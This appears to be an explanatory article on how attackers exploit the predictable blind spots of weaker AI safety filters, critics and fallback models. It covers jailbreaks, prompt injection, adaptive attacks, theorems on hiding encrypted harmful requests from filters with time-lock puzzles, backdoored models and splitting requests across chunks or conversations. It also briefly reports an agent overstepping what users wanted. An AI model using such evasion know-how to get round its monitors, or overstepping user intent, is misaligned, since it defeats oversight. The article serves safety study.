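# How adversaries exploit the predictable blind spots of deliberately weakened AI components

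## What a deliberately weakened component is and why its limits can be predicted

Most large AI products combine several models, some of them deliberately weakened. A weakened component is one that its developer gives less computing power, information, knowledge or authority than it could have. Typical examples are small models that screen messages to a large one, stand-in models with fewer dangerous skills, and helpers that are allowed to read files but not change them. These limits make a system cheaper or safer, but they also tend to leave a blind spot, a class of inputs that the component reliably misjudges. A person who works out which inputs it misjudges can write them on purpose.

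A single request can pass through several of these components. Suppose a technician at a virology laboratory asks an AI assistant why the freezer-inventory program keeps crashing, and pastes in a link to a forum thread about the bug. The request first goes to a filter, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags harmful requests or answers (also called a safety classifier or guard model). The filter scores the request and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The technician's request scores low, so it goes on to the protected model, the stronger model whose inputs and outputs the filter checks.

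The protected model needs the forum thread and delegates the reading to a subagent, a model that does one part of a larger task for another model. The subagent returns a summary that happens to name several pathogens from the inventory. The filter checks the summary too, and this time the score crosses the threshold. The system then uses a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. That model explains the bug easily because the task doesn't require advanced biology.

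### Four kinds of limit

The filter has to score every message quickly, so its developer picks a small model that uses less computing power than the model behind it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes this tradeoff for a filter that reasons step by step about a written policy. Running that filter on all content takes too much time and computing, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what it assesses.

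The capability gap is the difference between what the protected model can understand or do and what the filter can. It depends on more than size, because a small model can do well at a narrow task. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter filter labelled content correctly under several policies at once 43.6% of the time, about the same as the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking (43.2%). The gap is more likely to appear on inputs that need a skill the filter's narrow training didn't cover.

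A second kind of limit is on what information the component receives. Google's Chrome browser has an AI agent that can click and type on websites, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Anthropic made a similar choice in its programming assistant, Claude Code. The checker that approves actions in the user's place receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

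Some systems send flagged requests to a fallback model with less knowledge or skill. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology and hacking requests to weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Developers can also limit a model's knowledge during training. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard filters without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and concluded that its earlier worst-case risk estimates for the underlying models still applied.

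A component's authority is what it is allowed to do. According to Anthropic's documentation on subagents, Claude Code's built-in subagent for searching code can read files but can't write or edit them. Chrome's design separates websites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, although the first release tracked only the second group.

A single component often has several limits. Claude Code uses a "small, fast model" to read web pages. Claude Code cuts long pages to a fixed length before that model reads them, and for most pages the main model receives only the smaller model's answer. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes this arrangement as "lossy by design" and warns that when a page is reported not to mention something, the main model's prompt may not have asked about it.

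### Why developers impose them

Developers use most of the small models to save money and reduce delay. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules, raised computing costs by 23.7%. That increase gives a company that serves a very large number of requests a strong reason to look for a lighter filter.

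Withholding dangerous skill has a different logic. A model can't give away what it can't do, however cleverly someone asks.

Designers also limit a checker to keep it simple enough to trust. Parker concedes that Chrome's critic has less context, but says it also has an easier job. Hostile text on a web page can't directly influence a critic that never receives it. Anthropic tested the same idea in Claude Code and found that adding the agent's explanations and tool outputs made its checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Showing the checker only the commands reduced the misses further, but that version blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The best amount of information for this job is therefore well short of everything available.

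Limits on authority are meant to contain damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security, to AI agents, so that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. If hostile text takes over a subagent that can't send messages, the subagent can't mail anyone's files to a stranger. The paper also argues for enforcing limits in a small core of trusted software outside the model, because a smaller core offers less to attack. Rules that this core enforces should hold even if the protected model is itself the adversary.

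Developers set some of these limits for safety and others to save money. One test is whether the developer would keep the limit if computing were free. Google would presumably still keep web pages away from its critic, but Anthropic would have much less reason to cut long pages at a fixed length.

An attacker can exploit a limit whether it was set to save money or to improve safety. A component doesn't read text beyond its cut-off, and a critic that never receives the page can't tell whether the page or the user's own goal prompted an action. Anthropic accepts a version of this problem in Claude Code. If the user never named a particular job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The reason for a limit matters more to the defender, who can spend more to remove a cost limit but would bring back the original danger by removing a safety limit.

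### Errors that an attacker can aim at

A filter can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Some developers go further and keep a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless to catch harmful ones in disguise.

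Anthropic reports that its Claude Code checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The second sample is small, and those actions were mistakes by the agent, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

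That is systematic error, which an attacker can exploit repeatedly once they find it. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. The first misses at random, with an independent 5% chance on each attempt. An attacker who needs ten harmful answers should expect to make about 200 attempts, of which about 190 will be blocked, and each success is no help with the next request. The second filter catches everything except requests in one obscure style, which make up 5% of the test set and always get through. Finding that style may take a long time, but the attacker can then get ten answers in ten attempts.

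A standard test would give both filters the same score. Putting a second, independent filter with the same miss rate behind the one that misses at random would cut the misses to 0.25%, but a second filter behind the one with the blind spot helps only if it doesn't have the same blind spot.

Real filters are much more like the one with the blind spot. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested five filters and found, for each, a type of attack that got through at least 93% of the requests the filter normally flags. Kanwat picked the best attack for each filter after the fact, which inflates the numbers a little. But with the filter Shieldstral, neutral filler text got none of 75 harmful requests through, while text of similar length that exploited the filter's input format got all 75 through, a difference that is very hard to attribute to chance.

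Attackers exploit these errors in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model to produce something its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker, usually against the user. In the laboratory example, the technician could attempt a jailbreak, and a stranger posting in the forum thread could attempt a prompt injection through the subagent.

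The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the harmful result. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The remaining failures may not be random, though. When Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break the system, they found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. An average over many attempts is a poor measure of how much harm a single attack of that kind could do.

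### Why the limits are predictable

Developers publish a lot about their designs, partly because customers need to know what they are relying on. Anthropic's article on Claude Code names the model behind the checker and describes what the checker receives, how often it errs and which kinds of mistakes it misses most. Any user can also print the default rules with one command. Outsiders can often work out details that a company doesn't publish. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) found that a small model, Haiku 3.5, read web pages at the time and that the tool cut them off at 100 KB of text.

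These designs also last. That description dates from October 2025, and Anthropic's current reference still describes a small, fast model that reads pages cut to a fixed length. In a later description by Google Cloud, Chrome's critic still works from metadata alone. The details do change. For example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filter on 6 August 2026, about two months after the launch that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. An update like that may well fix a particular weakness, but the filter remains the same kind of component, so an attacker who understands that kind has a head start on the next version.

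Products share limits, too. The fixed part of the Claude Code checker's instructions is the same for every customer, and Anthropic uses automatic switching to a weaker model in Claude Opus 5 as well. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

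This evidence is only suggestive because exam questions and forecasts aren't attacks. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate attack prompts that got past four widely used filters, two of them OpenAI services, about 82% of the time on average. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that attacks similarly carry over between models that reason about safety before they answer. The weaker models were more vulnerable, with the attacks scoring 42.16 for harm on GPT-5.4-nano compared with 13.94 on Claude Opus 4.8.

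Finally, users can learn about a component's limits by using it, because every block, switch or answer gives them some information about where those limits are. Some systems also identify the limit that was reached. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, when a filter stops a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the reply identifies the classifier responsible. Honest customers need that information to understand the refusal, but there is no way to give it to them without also giving it to adversaries.

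### Static and adaptive attackers

This affects how to read a claim that a defence works. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks, so it can miss blind spots that an adaptive attacker could find by changing the attack according to how the defence responds. New prompts can also expose blind spots, even in a static test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten filters on public test prompts and on new ones, and one scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Another dropped only 6.5 points but had lower overall accuracy, so the filter with the best published score is not necessarily the best choice.

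The drop is larger against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, at least three of them small fine-tuned classifiers. Automated attacks beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

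Those attackers had advantages that a real attacker may lack. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and their automated search received each detector's confidence score after every try. The human competitors worked with less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Many of the winning texts didn't look harmful when read out of context, and a detector could have flagged them only by also blocking a lot more harmless material.

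## Filters with less computing power than the model they protect

Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated were small. Better training might remove some of their blind spots, but there is a theoretical limit to what it can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

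### What the theorem rules out

The main result, Theorem 1, involves honest users, an attacker, the protected model, and a filter that checks only the prompts. Honest users write innocent prompts, which Ball and colleagues represent as the output of a simple text generator. The attacker writes prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

The filter's developer can train it on real data and send test prompts to the model during that training. Once in use, the filter sees only the prompt. It has no access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behavior) and has much less time than the model. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

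The theorem starts from any model that would answer some harmful requests and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It establishes that there is a modified version of the model, and a way of writing attack prompts for it, with three properties:

- The attack prompts get almost exactly the answers that the original model would give to the same harmful requests in plain text.
- The modified model treats innocent prompts just as the original does, except in rare cases.
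- Any filter that runs much faster than the model does barely better than chance at telling the attack prompts from the innocent ones.

A single way of writing attack prompts works against every fast filter, so the defender gains nothing by retraining the filter on attacks it has missed. Making the filter stricter doesn't help either. A filter that blocks 10% of innocent prompts will still block only about 10% of attack prompts, and the attacker can try again.

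### Time-lock puzzles

The attacker needs to write something that the model can read but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps. Each step depends on the one before, so running extra computers in parallel doesn't help.

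The original puzzle design uses repeated squaring. The puzzle-maker multiplies two prime numbers to get N, then picks a starting number and a number of steps, t. The solver has to square the starting number, keep only the remainder after division by N, then do the same to that remainder, and so on for t steps.

Suppose N = 11 × 23 = 253, the starting number is 2 and t = 10. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The next gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253. The remaining seven, reduced in the same way, give 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71, the solution. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

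Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut by working out φ(N), the number of integers from 1 to N that share no factor with N. Here that is 10 × 22 = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2 to the power 220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so multiples of 220 in the exponent don't change the result. Since 1,024 = 4 × 220 + 144, the puzzle-maker can replace the exponent 1,024 with 144 and get the same answer, 71.

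This shortcut helps little here, because 2¹⁴⁴ still takes eight multiplications. But the reduced exponent stays below 220 however large t is. When t is one million, the solver needs a million squarings, while the puzzle-maker needs a few dozen multiplications in all. Because anyone can factor 253, real puzzles use an N with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

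For the theorem, the attacker sets t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary prompt

A filter could block any prompt that contains a long string of random-looking digits. Ball and colleagues get around this by hiding the puzzle in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one at random. Suppose a message is equally likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". Instead of picking at random, a writer could use "Hi" for 0 and "Hello" for 1, and so record one digit of a hidden string. If the string looks random, the text looks just like text with nothing hidden in it.

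Real word choices rarely have even odds. If a word has a one-in-four chance, two coin tosses can decide whether to use it. If the writer doesn't use it, three of the four possible results remain, and a reader can't tell which one came up. The method in the proof carries this leftover randomness forward to the next choice, so the reader can eventually recover the whole string.

The attacker's string contains the puzzle, along with the harmful request encrypted using the puzzle's solution as the key. The modified model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. If the result is on its list of harmful requests, the model answers it. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt as usual. A fast filter can recover the string too, but without the solution it can't distinguish the string from random digits.

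Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the hiding place differently, with the attacker entering the puzzle as the model's "seed", a number that some models let users set to vary the answers. A developer could prevent that by removing the setting, but that would not stop a puzzle hidden in the wording of the prompt.

The hidden request has to be short, at least in the 2025 proof, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the cryptographic key's length. It is therefore more like an entry number in a list of harmful requests than an instruction the attacker can word freely.

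### What the theorem assumes

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades and nobody has found one. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor N and break this design, though newer time-lock puzzles rely on a problem that may resist quantum computers. The 2025 proof covers only repeated squaring, and Ball and colleagues left open whether it extends to every time-lock puzzle.

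The attack works only if innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for the hidden string. A general chatbot easily meets this condition, but a service that accepts only a few hundred fixed questions doesn't, and a very small filter could protect it by checking each prompt against the list. The attacker also needs a text generator that imitates some group of honest users, which Ball and colleagues expect to be easy to obtain for chatbots with millions of users.

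Theorem 1 also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Knowing all the weights wouldn't help a fast filter solve the puzzle in time, because the modified model contains no secret key. Weights are more useful to an auditor, who might find the puzzle-solving mode before anyone deploys the model. A filter gains more from the internal signals as the model runs, because by then the model has solved the puzzle and decrypted the request. The theorem therefore doesn't cover activation probes, small classifiers that read those signals instead of the text, even if they use very little compute.

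The theorem requires a larger speed gap between the filter and the model than "less computing power" suggests. If the model takes about t steps to produce each token (a word or part of a word), the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If t is a trillion, then ignoring constant factors, the limit would be about one-sixteenth of the model's time for an ε of 0.9 and one-millionth for an ε of 0.5.

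Only steps that must happen one after another count. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, point out that a filter gains nothing here by running many checks in parallel. A filter's size is therefore only a rough guide to whether the theorem covers it. A small filter that reasons at length before deciding might take more sequential steps than a larger one that answers at once.

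In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a version of the paper revised for a 2026 conference, Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that the assumed gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic. They note that Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and that models like GPT-5 are significantly larger. This is good evidence that filters are usually weaker, but it doesn't establish that they are weaker by as much as the theorem requires.

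### Shared keys, output filters and filters that rewrite

Four more theorems in the 2025 paper cover other kinds of filter or assume the attacker has more help. Several apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Such a filter can be slower than the model it protects but can't break the encryption by brute force.

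| Theorem | What the filter does | Which filters fail | Main assumption | Key shared between attacker and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts or rejects prompts | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | None |
| 2 | Accepts or rejects prompts | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | A secret key |
| 3 | Accepts or rejects prompts | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | The model's public key, which the filter also knows |
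| 4 | Accepts or rejects answers | Even some slower than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut, and harm can be extremely hard to compute | None |
| 5 | Rewrites or rejects prompts | All that run in polynomial time | A watermark can survive the filter's edits | A secret key |

Theorems 2 and 3 replace the puzzle with ordinary encryption. The model has the key that decrypts the message and the filter doesn't, so giving the filter more time makes no practical difference. In Theorem 3 the attacker needs only the public key, which anyone can look up, but somebody must first have built the matching private key into the model. Such a model has a deliberate back door, and Ball and colleagues accept that this may be uncommon.

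Output filters need a separate theorem because the model in Theorem 1 gives its harmful answer in plain text, so an output filter could catch it even after the prompt filter had failed. In Theorem 4, the modified model hides a puzzle in its answer. Neither the filter nor the model could solve the puzzle, but the model can make it quickly. Under a new measure of harm, the answer is harmful if the solved puzzle contains something harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from safe ones.

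The proof changes the definition of harm as well as the model, which makes it less relevant to harms that people can recognise by reading the output. Ball and colleagues defend this set-up by pointing out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to judge. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Villa, Kohno and colleagues face a similar difficulty in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). They treat harmlessness as a condition that each result either meets or fails, but acknowledge that in practice it depends on the perspectives of users and societies.

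The 2026 version also describes a more concrete case, in which the model locks its answer in a time-lock puzzle and the user spends the time to unlock it. An earlier argument by Glukhov and colleagues required the user and the model to share a secret. The puzzle removes that requirement, but the model still has to cooperate by locking the answer.

Theorem 5 is about filters that rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. An attacker can target such a filter with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a text that someone with the right key can detect. The modified model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the watermark. Changing the words of a prompt should destroy a message hidden in them, but a watermark may survive every edit that the filter can make. The filter then has to reject the prompt or let the attack through, and it can't tell which prompts to reject.

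The formal version of Theorem 5 requires a shared key, which the short statement leaves out. The result also depends on how heavily the filter edits prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no existing watermark resists all edits, so the theorem would not apply to a filter that rewrote prompts more thoroughly than the watermark could withstand. Such a filter would also be more likely to change what honest users had asked.

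### From the proof to real models

One objection to the proof is that nobody would build the model it uses, which searches every prompt for a hidden string, treats the string as a puzzle and follows whatever instructions it finds inside. Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem doesn't imply that any given deployed model is vulnerable, because the proof builds a new wrapper around the original model. The theorem also doesn't show how many real models have a comparable weakness. Quanta's conclusion that there will always be a way to bypass any defense developers build is much broader than the result.

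Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum network. The attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The example is a good reason to take contrived attacks seriously, but it is one case, chosen because the attack succeeded. The Ethereum flaw was also in software already in use, whereas someone would first have to build the model described in the proof.

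The 2026 version adds the stronger reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, might require a filter without having access to the model behind it. That filter would have to work for every possible model, so a single counterexample would rule out a guarantee. The reply is weaker when a company filters its own model, because the company can examine the weights and control the training.

Researchers have also shown a simpler form of the gap in deployed products, where encoded requests got past weak filters and the protected models gave harmful answers.

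Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly extended the pessimistic conclusion. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) starts from the idea that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, so a filter with limited computing power has to catch the rest. Dutt et al. tested several kinds of filter around a range of current models, using increasing numbers of queries. The rate of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter.

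This is weak evidence for a permanent floor. Dutt and colleagues judged harm by keywords, so some of the remaining "harmful" answers may have been harmless text containing alarming words. The filters were simple, and one of them also scored answers by keywords. A plateau in that experiment could come from poor filters or poor measurement as easily as from a limit on computing power.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematics, to the guardrails on AI systems, without starting from the speed gap. NIST, the US standards agency, has publicised a proof of this kind, which shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. This is sensible advice for ordinary attacks, but updates wouldn't defeat the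 attack in Theorem 1 as long as the filter still ran too briefly to solve the puzzle.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the filtering theorems to support the much wider claim that no method can guarantee safe behaviour in general. It accepts that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The theorems fit this distinction, since a developer can get around Theorem 1 by restricting the permitted prompts or by reading the model's internal signals.

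### Whether a guardrail must match the model it guards

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence and its judgment are inseparable. In the 2026 version they also argue that developers must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. The theorems don't establish this second claim, because a filter with half the model's computing power may be too strong for Theorem 1 to apply, and one that reads the model's internal signals can reuse work the model has already done.

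A filter with as much computing power as the model might not be enough either. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, but that attackers could perhaps design inputs to fool it. The developer would also need some assurance that the filter behaves well, which is the problem they had with the original model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) had already proposed a guardrail, called "Scientist AI", that must be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards". It would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an answer or action would cause harm and block it if that probability exceeded a threshold.

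Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted AI if a trustworthy one of similar ability and cost were available. They also ask why a Scientist AI as trustworthy as its designers hope would need a second AI to check its work.

The original proposal has reasonable answers to both questions. Bengio and colleagues expect that people may build AI agents despite the risks, so there would be agents to guard even if a safer alternative existed. A Scientist AI would need a guardrail too, because even an honest AI with no goals could give dangerous help to users with bad intentions. Someone could ask it to help design a biological weapon, or connect it to software that carried out whatever plan it rated most likely to succeed.

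Bengio and colleagues would also let the guardrail run for longer when necessary. They argue that a neural network's immediate answer, like a person's first intuition, is easier to manipulate. With extra time, the guardrail could work through explanations and arguments before estimating a probability, and perhaps repair a weakness during an attack. This could work well against attacks that look unusual. Against the attack in Theorem 1, however, no quick check could pick out the prompts that needed more time. The guardrail would have to run for longer on every prompt, which would remove most of the reduction in computing gained by using a weaker filter.

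Theorem 4 is a harder problem for the proposal because it applies even when the guardrail is stronger than the model. Bengio and colleagues want a cautious guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible reading of the safety rules makes a violation too likely. But when safe and harmful answers look the same to the guardrail, making it more cautious blocks safe answers along with harmful ones.

The two groups are partly applying different standards. Ball and colleagues show that filters can't offer a guarantee in the worst case. Bengio and colleagues accept imperfect assurance and compare it to aviation, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A filter could meet a standard like that in ordinary use even if the theorems are correct. The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the rare failures.

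Ball and colleagues also infer from Theorem 4 that judgment sometimes requires the ability to act, because the harm of some actions can be learned only by carrying them out. That follows in the theorem's setting, where no efficient filter can compute the harm in advance. The inference is much less persuasive for cases such as a recipe for a known poison, which an expert can recognise as dangerous by reading it.

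## Filters that see only part of the exchange

An expert can recognise the recipe for a known poison by reading it, but only if the recipe is complete and in plain words. Many filters receive an answer without its question, a long document one page at a time, or only one of several conversations. Such a filter may misclassify the part it receives even if it could classify the whole correctly. More computing power doesn't necessarily help, because the filter lacks information.

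### Answers checked without their questions

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used two filters. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the protected model's answer as the model wrote it. The model had both texts, but neither filter checked the answer together with the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the filters. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer prompt whose parts each looked harmless. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that the output filter received innocuous-looking text, which sometimes nobody could understand without the prompt.

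Disguises like these also make the protected model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer every few tokens as the model writes it. A code word that looks harmless in the answer is easier to spot beside the prompt that introduced it. Scattered requests are also easier to catch, because the model often reassembles the parts recognisably in its answer.

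The new filter needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the existing type of input filter, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and showed it the answer as well as the input. They asked testers to find attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

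| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk attacks found | 13 | 2 |
| High-risk attacks per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find one of those | 27 hours | 100 hours |

In January 2026, Anthropic said that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half, based on the fall in the rate of high-risk attacks. But the counts are so small that, if the two systems had been equally strong, chance would have produced a split this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. Attacks that worked on all eight questions were only about a quarter rarer per query. The 100-hour figure comes from a single case that the tester timed.

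It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the added context. The old output filter was a smaller model than Haiku 3.5, so the exchange classifier had more compute as well as more information for judging answers. The larger model also raised the filters' compute use by 50%. If the first version's overhead of 23.7% is the right starting point, the filters would add about 36% to the compute needed to run the protected model. Anthropic has since reduced the overhead by using a lightweight first check to decide which exchanges need a closer look.

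Even so, there is another argument for exchange classifiers besides those 15 attacks. An encoded answer may contain nothing that any filter could recognise without the key, and the key is in the prompt.

### Long inputs checked in pieces

The exchange may be too long for the filter to read at once. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.1, which accepts about 400,000 tokens, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta that reads 512, or roughly a page. A developer using such a filter can either check only the first page or split the input into pieces, score each one separately and combine the scores, usually by taking the highest.

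A full-length input would make about 780 pieces. The filter checks each piece separately, without the context that the protected model has when it processes them as one text. Zhou and colleagues found that several filters that reliably caught a malicious instruction in a short prompt could miss it in a very long one, even when neighbouring pieces overlapped.

Overlapping consecutive pieces of text is the remedy that takes the least computation. It helps when a cut happens to fall in the middle of a suspicious passage, but if each piece shares half its text with the next, the filter has to process everything twice.

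Lowering the threshold can cause many false positives on long inputs, because every extra piece is another chance for one. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000. If those errors were independent, it would flag 54% of harmless inputs that were 780 pieces long. To flag only one such input in 1,000, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the filter wrongly flagged only one harmless piece in about 780,000, and it would then miss more harmful pieces. Real errors cluster within a document, so the figures would be less extreme, but long inputs still give the developer a reason to choose a filter that misses more harmful content.

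A developer can also combine the scores differently, so that many mildly suspicious pieces count for more than one. But this can flag harmless texts such as a toxicology textbook, which is mildly suspicious on nearly every page. Combining scores also can't recover the information the filter discarded when it turned each page into a number. To catch two sentences that are harmful only in combination, the filter needs a window wide enough to read them together. Widening the window is the most thorough remedy, but it also takes the most computation.

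### Harmful tasks spread over several conversations

A filter that reads an entire conversation may still have no access to the user's other conversations. Suppose someone asks how a company's login page works and, a week later in a new chat, asks about a flaw in a particular piece of software. Each question has plenty of innocent explanations, and together they look like preparation for a break-in only to someone who knows that the same person asked both.

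The protected model often lacks the information that the filter is missing. With long inputs, the model assembles the parts, but here the user does, perhaps with help from another company's model. There may be no capability gap between the filter and the model, and a filter as capable as the model would make the same mistake.

The remedy is to let safeguards use context from other conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved how its safeguards handle such context for Astra, a model it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. For accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of security requests and the monitoring systems take in more context.

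The cross-conversation checks are a plausible idea, but there is little evidence so far of how well they work, and OpenAI hasn't published a measured effect. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but those figures measure the models' own refusals.

Checks of this kind require more computing and reduce privacy, because the company has to keep old conversations and have a system read them again. Mistakes also do more harm to honest users, since a wrong rating for an account affects everything its owner asks afterwards, while a false positive on a single request blocks only that request. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards as a whole to create more friction at launch than it eventually intends, and says they may interrupt work not directly related to security.

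The checks also work only when the company can tell that the conversations belong to one person, and no company can see what a user asked a competitor.

### Topics, languages and images

Sometimes the filter receives exactly what the protected model receives, but its narrower training leaves it weak on some subjects.

In *POLY-GUARD* (June 2025), Kang, Chen and colleagues measured how uneven the results are by testing 19 filters in eight domains. They collected more than 150 real safety policies, such as platform rules, professional guidelines and regulations, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had language models write examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics.

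The table gives F1 scores for five of the filters. F1 combines the share of harmful examples a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Filter | Messaging | EU privacy law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
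| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

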